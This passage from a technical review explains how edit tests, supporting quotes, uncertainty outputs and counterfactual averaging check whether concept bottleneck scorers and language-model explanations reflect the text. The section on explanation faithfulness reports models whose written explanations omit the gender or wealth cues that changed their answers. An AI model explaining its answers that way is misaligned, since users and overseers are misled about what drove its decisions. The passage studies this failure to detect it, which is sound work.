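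As with correlated cues, outside knowledge can improve an estimate of the facts, but it must not replace evidence from the text in a score presented as a property of the text. The layoff example is consistent with this because the company does announce layoffs, and background knowledge helps to interpret the announcement. The text in the choir example contains nothing about the person's work to interpret.

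Unmasked transcripts predict better, but that doesn't settle the question either. Wu and colleagues used calls from after the model's training data ended, so that data is unlikely to have covered the downgrades. But it could still have covered the companies' earlier finances. If a liquidity score predicts better because it reflects an old debt problem from the training data, it is less faithful to the transcript even though it is more useful for forecasting.

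There is also a practical reason to separate what diners wrote from what the model remembers about a restaurant. Models fill gaps from memory far more often for famous names than for obscure ones, so complaints about prices could appear more common in reviews of famous restaurants even if diners wrote the same things about both. If reputation helps predict the rating, a developer can add it as a separate input labelled as outside information, so that the explanation shows where it came from.

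### Abstention and uncertainty estimates

The simplest precaution is to give the scorer an option for when the text doesn't contain the answer, such as the "unknown" label in the restaurant bottleneck of Tan and colleagues. But a model may not use it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. GPT-4o chose it only 38% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o is an old model, and the perfect record of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on missing occupations shows that newer ones can do much better.

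A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain, because the model can be sure of a remembered answer and repeat it every time. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes three copies of a question and its evidence with invented names, translates the answers back, and abstains if fewer than two of the three match the original answer. On passages that were misleading or did not contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained 5% of the time by default, 16% under a rule to abstain when repeated answers disagreed, and 70% with the name swaps. On a set of questions with adequate evidence, it abstained only 0.3% of the time with the swaps. A concept score needs no translating back, so the equivalent test is whether the score stays the same when the names change.

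*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates two kinds of uncertainty for bottlenecks with trained readouts. Disagreement among five readouts is meant to reflect what the model hasn't learned. A separate output, trained on annotators' responses to CEBaB's restaurant reviews, is meant to reflect ambiguity in the text. This output's correlation with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" for a concept was 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.36 for the best existing method. Most of that advantage comes from the training, since the correlation also dropped to 0.36 without the separate output.

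"Unknown" is an odd measure of ambiguity, though. If a review never mentions noise, all five annotators should answer "unknown", which gives the highest possible value even though they agree completely. The output is probably better understood as an estimate of whether the review lacks evidence about the concept. That makes it more useful for catching hallucinated concepts, because a developer could distrust a high noise score whenever this output is also high. An edit test could delete a review's comment about noise and check whether the output rises. Disagreement among the five readouts is less helpful, because readouts trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

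*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* offers mathematical guarantees for machine-generated concept labels, but its method has so far been tested only on images. A language model lists concepts for each class, an object detector looks for them in each image, and the method keeps those detected with enough confidence. It uses a separate set of images to set the confidence cut-off so that three average losses stay below chosen limits on new images of the same kind. The losses are low when the chosen concepts fit the image's class better than they fit other classes, cover the class's full list of concepts, and are varied.

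None of these losses measures whether a concept is in the picture. Adding a concept from the class's list can never raise any of them, even if the concept is absent. The guarantee therefore does not limit hallucinated concepts. To limit them, a guarantee would need a loss based on people's judgements of which concepts are present.

### Requiring a quote

A developer can also require the scorer to quote the passage that justifies each score, as the scorer of Ludan and colleagues does. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when grading texts against a checklist. For a specific claim or error, the model must quote a sentence, and a program checks that the quoted words appear in the text. For qualities such as organisation, the model must quote a passage from a paragraph, and for tone or overall flow it must quote several passages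 from across the document. When no short quote can justify the score for a criterion, the system marks that criterion as less certain or sends it to a person.

Removing the evidence step lowered agreement with human graders by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a difference small enough to be noise. The step's main benefit is that it lets people check the scores. But the prompt requires a fixed number of quotes for every trait, which would work badly for restaurant concepts because a scorer that had to quote the pasta review on high prices could only quote something irrelevant. Wu and colleagues instead let the model return neither a score nor a quote when a transcript has no evidence about a factor.

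A genuine quote may also fail to support the claim attached to it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and required a verbatim quote for every claim. Claude Opus 5 provided one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%, according to a language-model judge. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In most of the failures, the quote supported some details of the claim but not others. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guidelines for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the usual fault was quoting too little rather than inventing claims. A claim such as "This review complains about high prices" is much simpler, so a single quote should support it more easily.

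The judge in that study saw only the question, the claim and the quotes. In a similar check for concept scores, a second model would see the quote and the concept's definition, but not the restaurant's name or the rest of the review. It should then reject "we waited an hour for our plates" as evidence of high prices. This protects against false reports that a concept is present, but it can't catch a missed complaint, because there is no quote to check when a concept is scored 0 as unmentioned.

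The scorer might produce a relevant quote even after basing the score on something else. When Wu and colleagues masked the transcripts, the model still scored companies' competitive position almost as often as before, but it kept the same supporting passage in only 34% of cases. An edit test can check for this by deleting the quoted passage and scoring the text again. If the score stays the same and the new quote also supports it, the text probably contained more than one piece of evidence. If the score stays the same but the new quote is irrelevant, the score probably didn't depend on the first quote.

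## What an edited score does to the final prediction

A bottleneck model predicts a review's label from its concept scores, so a researcher can run the original and edited reviews through the model and compare both the scores and the predicted labels. Suppose the edit changes slow service to prompt service. If the slow service score falls but the predicted rating stays the same, the score has responded correctly, and the predictor may give it little weight. If the rating rises but the slow service score stays the same, some other score must have changed, because the scores are the predictor's only input.

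### The causal effect of a concept on a label

Measuring how an edit changes a label doesn't require concept scores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the *causal concept effect* for ordinary image classifiers. For a concept C and a classifier f, it is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over inputs, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present while changing nothing else. This is different from selecting inputs that already have the concept. For example, cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, so photographs with cars get higher bicycle scores on average. But if editing out the cars leaves the bicycle scores unchanged, cars have no causal effect on those scores.

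Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference with pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change the prediction, and colour's causal effect was zero. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, still gave colour an importance of 1.0.

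*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to text. One example is a sentiment classifier for political news. Writers choose different adjectives for different politicians, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives also compares articles about different people. Feder and colleagues thought realistic counterfactual texts were too hard to generate, so they changed the classifier's internal representation of the text instead. They trained a second copy of the underlying language model, with one concept removed from its representations and others retained, then compared the two copies' predictions.

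Their version of the effect adds up the absolute changes in the average probability of each class. If the averages go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The sum can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a class's probability moved in the right direction.

An average can also hide what happens in a particular review. Abraham and colleagues therefore use the *individual causal concept effect*, which for one edit pair is simply

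f(x′) − f(x)

Averaging the individual effect over all pairs with the same kind of edit estimates the causal concept effect. The individual effect is the right one for checking the explanation of a single prediction, if the edit is good. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that nobody observes the review the same diner would have written after a better evening, so even a careful human edit is an approximation.

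The effect also depends on what the editor holds fixed. In LIBERTy's nurse interviews, the *total* effect of gender on a label includes the effect gender has through the nurse's department, while the *direct* effect holds the department fixed. Edits that change one concept and leave the others unchanged estimate the direct effect, the one to compare with a bottleneck's list of contributions.

### Splitting the label change into score changes

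If the predictor is a weighted sum, the change in the label follows exactly from the changes in the scores. Writing Δ for the value after the edit minus the value before, the baseline b cancels and

Δy = w₁·Δs₁ + w₂·Δs₂ + … + w_K·Δs_K

In the pasta review example, which uses invented scores, editing the text to make the service faster lowered the slow-service score from 0.8 to 0.3 and the good-food score from 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose the model predicts a rating out of ten from these two scores, with a baseline of 5, a weight of +2 for good food and a weight of −3 for slow service. A selective scorer would have left the good-food score unchanged, and a scorer that responded fully would have lowered the slow-service score by the score gap of 0.7.

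| | Good food: change × weight | Slow service: change × weight | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scorer | −0.2 × 2 = −0.4 | −0.5 × −3 = +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Selective, fully responsive scorer | 0 × 2 = 0 | −0.7 × −3 = +2.1 | +2.1 |

The predicted rating rises from 4.4 to 5.5, but it should have reached 6.5. Of the missing point, 0.6 comes from the slow service score falling too little and 0.4 from the good food score falling when it should have stayed the same. Someone who looked only at the rating would see it move in the right direction and might miss both errors.

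The weights determine how much each scoring error affects the label. If the "good food" score wrongly moved by 0.2 but had a weight of only 0.1, the rating would hardly change. The error would still be a failure of selectivity, and it could become important if a developer reused the scorer with a different predictor.

For a yes-or-no label, the same sum gives the change in the log-odds. Rounding the prediction to whole stars, or to "yes" and "no", can hide the change, just as coarse concept scores can, so researchers should save the unrounded output. If the predictor is a neural network with several layers, the contributions no longer add up this way, and the effect of one score can depend on the others.

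### Right label, wrong scores

Errors in two scores can cancel. Suppose a scorer partly measures general cheerfulness. After the service edit, its slow service score falls by only 0.3 and its good food score *rises* by 0.6. The rating changes by

2 × 0.6 + (−3) × (−0.3) = 1.2 + 0.9 = +2.1

The selective scorer produced the same result, but the explanation now attributes more than half of the improvement to food, which didn't change. With K concepts, a correct label change imposes only one equation on the K score changes, so many wrong combinations satisfy it.

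The cancellation doesn't have to be a coincidence, because the predictor's weights can compensate for errors in the scores. Let F be 1 if the food is good and 0 otherwise, let S be 1 if the service is slow and 0 otherwise, and suppose that diners' ratings are exactly 5 + 2F − 3S. The scorer gets S right but marks the food down whenever the service is slow, so its food score is F − 0.5S. A regression on these two scores will learn a weight of +2 for food and −2 for slow service, because

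2(F − 0.5S) − 2S = 2F − 3S

The predicted rating is now correct for every review, before and after any edit to the food or service. But when an edit removes slow service, the food score rises by 0.5, and the explanation attributes 1 of the 3 points gained to food. A test based only on labels could not detect this, however many edits it used.

### Changing the scores directly

Developers of bottlenecks often test them by changing the scores directly, which they call an intervention. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which presents synthetic benchmarks for bottlenecks, distinguishes a user who corrects a predicted concept from one who edits the raw input to switch a concept on or off. Only editing the input tests the scorer, because a corrected score replaces the scorer's output.

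Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the concept scores in their grading model with wrong ones. On one dataset, this lowered grading accuracy from 0.70 to 0.275, while random replacements lowered it to 0.375. Replacing scores with correct ones improved accuracy. They conclude that the bottleneck determines the grade, which is a fair reading. But the students' answers never changed, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would follow a change in an answer.

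The S-Learner, one of the explanation methods that Abraham and colleagues compare on CEBaB, works similarly. It predicts the four aspect labels from a review, fits a logistic regression from those labels to another classifier's output, and then changes one label by hand. This is close to using a linear bottleneck to explain another model. Because the other three labels stay fixed, the estimated effect leaves out any false changes that a real edit would cause in them.

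Combining both kinds of change can locate a fault. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) notes that a wrong label can come from a wrong concept score, a predictor that relies on misleading correlations, or a list of concepts too short for the task. With CEBaB's human labels and star ratings, a researcher can compare the change in people's ratings, the change the model predicts from its own scores, and the change it predicts from people's concept labels. Suppose these are +2.5, +1.1 and +2.1 for the pasta review. The gap of 1.0 between the last two comes from the scorer, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the predictor's weights or from concepts missing from the list.

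This diagnosis can go wrong if the weights have adapted to faulty scores. In the example where the regression learned −2 for slow service, replacing the faulty food score with the correct one would make the model overrate every slow review by a point. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports a real case in an image model trained jointly on concepts and labels, with much more weight on label accuracy than on concept accuracy. Giving that model the true concepts slightly increased its label error.

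Substituting correct concept scores can increase the error in the final prediction even when the scorer made no mistakes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) intervened on bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, and the label error rose to more than seven times its original level. The paper attributes this to setting "void" concepts to zero, which is similar to treating a concept that a review doesn't mention as absent. A researcher who replaces scores by hand must therefore handle missing evidence the same way the predictor's training data did.

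### Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

A language model can also answer a question directly and explain its answer in words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used edits to check whether such explanations name the concepts that affect the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages and genders of two job candidates.
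2. GPT-4o edits the question to remove one concept or, in some tests, to swap its values between the two people.
3. The tested model answers the original and edited questions 50 times each, with an explanation each time.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and records which concepts each one implies were influential.

The causal effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after an edit. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A statistical model pools information from related concepts to make the estimates less noisy. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept.

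In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 had to pick either a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the candidates swapped genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender, which is the kind of failure the study was designed to detect.

The main experiments used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 about medical cases. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

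| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but individual questions show clear problems. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. All three models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question. When GPT-4o edited the question to remove the men's wealth, the two GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the models decline to choose when a question mentioned social identity, although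 the models' explanations cited only the ambiguity of the evidence.

Explanations can be incomplete even when the correlation is high. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and almost never appeared in its explanations. A low effect can also be misleading. In a medical question about a young woman with signs of an eating disorder, removing either the disorder or her view of her own weight barely changed any model's answers, probably because each fact suggests the other.

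Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, report scores of 0.62 to 0.78 for three newer open models on a modified version of the social bias questions. To improve faithfulness, they propose removing every concept the explanation doesn't credit and asking the question again. On factual questions with a planted hint about the answer, this raised faithfulness from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. On the social bias questions, it helped Gemma but made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B, because Qwen's explanations credited different concepts each time and so the method kept removing different information.

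These studies test the explanations that models write. The models don't rate how far a concept is present, and their answers don't have to depend on their explanations, so an explanation can omit something that influenced the answer. A linear bottleneck's explanation can't omit an influential score, because the contributions it lists add up to the prediction. But it can still be wrong if the score it calls "good food" also reflects the service.

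The same kind of edit could still reveal hidden influences on a bottleneck. Suppose a model rates job applications from scores for experience and communication, and the rating changes when an editor changes only the applicant's gender. The explanation doesn't mention gender because it isn't one of the listed concepts. But at least one score must have changed, and multiplying each score's change by its weight shows which scores changed the rating.

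### Averaging over edits to remove a shortcut

Edits might also help to repair a model, not just test it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use them to reduce reliance on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicted the label in training but may not do so later. For each text x, an editor writes one version for every possible value v of the shortcut. The model classifies all of them, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

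prediction(x) = Σ a_v · f(x with the shortcut set to v)

The weights a_v add up to 1. If the edits are perfect and the weights don't depend on the shortcut's original value, the prediction doesn't depend on it either.

Equal weights are the simplest choice. Suppose a classifier distinguishes paralegals from attorneys, the two jobs are equally common in its training data, and 95% of the paralegals but only 5% of the attorneys are women. Under the paper's assumptions, writing the biography about a woman adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the log-odds of "paralegal", and writing it about a man subtracts 2.94. If the rest of the biography implies a 0.73 probability of "paralegal", the model gives 0.98 for the female version and 0.13 for the male one. Their unweighted average is 0.55. This average no longer depends on the person's gender and ranks biographies in the right order, but it is too close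 to 0.5 compared with the 0.73 implied by the rest of the biography.

The best weights are the probabilities of each gender in the training data, given the rest of the biography. Here they are 0.71 for a woman and 0.29 for a man, which again give 0.73. Matton and colleagues estimate such weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text. Because this can fail, they also propose Select-CTTA, which runs three checks on unlabelled texts and uses equal weights if any check fails.

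The experiments used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were biographies, and maths solutions followed by a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". The models were fine-tuned on data with a 95% shortcut, either to predict all the words and the label or to predict only the label. The table gives the average AUROC, first on tests that reversed the shortcut and then on tests that kept it.

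| Task and training | Reversed: no edits | Reversed: Select-CTTA | Kept: no edits | Kept: Select-CTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, all words | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| Biographies, label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.992 | 0.945 |
| Maths, all words | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.961 | 0.725 |
| Maths, label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.964 | 0.676 |

The improvement on the reversed tests is large, and for biographies it brings the models roughly level with ones trained on balanced data (0.938 and 0.945). But when the shortcut still works, removing it lowers accuracy, especially on the maths task. The estimated weights also did badly in models trained only on the label, with an AUROC of 0.814 on reversed biographies, compared with 0.945 for equal weights. Without fine-tuning, the method raised AUROC on reversed biographies only from 0.762 to 0.792.

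The choice of biographies also favoured the method. Claude Opus wrote the gender edits, and Matton and colleagues kept only the paralegals whose biographies it could successfully rewrite as male, female and neutral. At least 228 of the 276 male paralegal biographies in the reversed test were edited versions of women's biographies, so the results are weaker evidence about texts that are hard to edit.

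In principle, the same averaging could repair a concept scorer that isn't selective. The earlier score equals 1 for slow service plus 0.5 for bad food. Averaging it over a version of each review with good food and a version with bad food gives 1.25 for every review with slow service and 0.25 for every review with prompt service. The averaged score no longer depends on the food, slow service still raises it by 1, and the predictor's baseline can absorb the extra 0.25. This method edits the nuisance concept, whereas the subtraction that Li and colleagues propose edits out the target concept.

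Averaging scores over edited versions of a review can't fix a scorer that doesn't respond to its concept. If the scorer treats "not slow" as "slow" in every version, the average will contain the same mistake. Like Klein's remedies, averaging also requires someone to name the nuisance first, and a bottleneck has many nuisances. With 20 concepts that can each be present or absent, covering every combination of the other 19 would take 2¹⁹ = 524,288 versions of each review for each score. Removing all the other concepts at once would take only one edit per score, but that is almost the same as extracting the comments about the service and scoring those alone, which is simpler.

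A repaired scorer would also need a new test, because if an editor reliably produces the same good-food and bad-food versions from any review, the averaged score cannot change when that editor changes what a review says about food, however poor the original scorer is. Human edits such as CEBaB's would be a fairer test of selectivity.

Finally, the developer would have to refit the predictor. In the example where the food score fell by 0.5 whenever the service was slow, the regression had compensated by using a weight of −2 for slow service instead of −3. Averaging the food score over versions of the text with prompt and slow service would remove its error, but with the old weights, an edit that removed slow service would now raise the predicted rating by 2 points instead of 3. Refitting would change the weight to −3 and restore the correct prediction.
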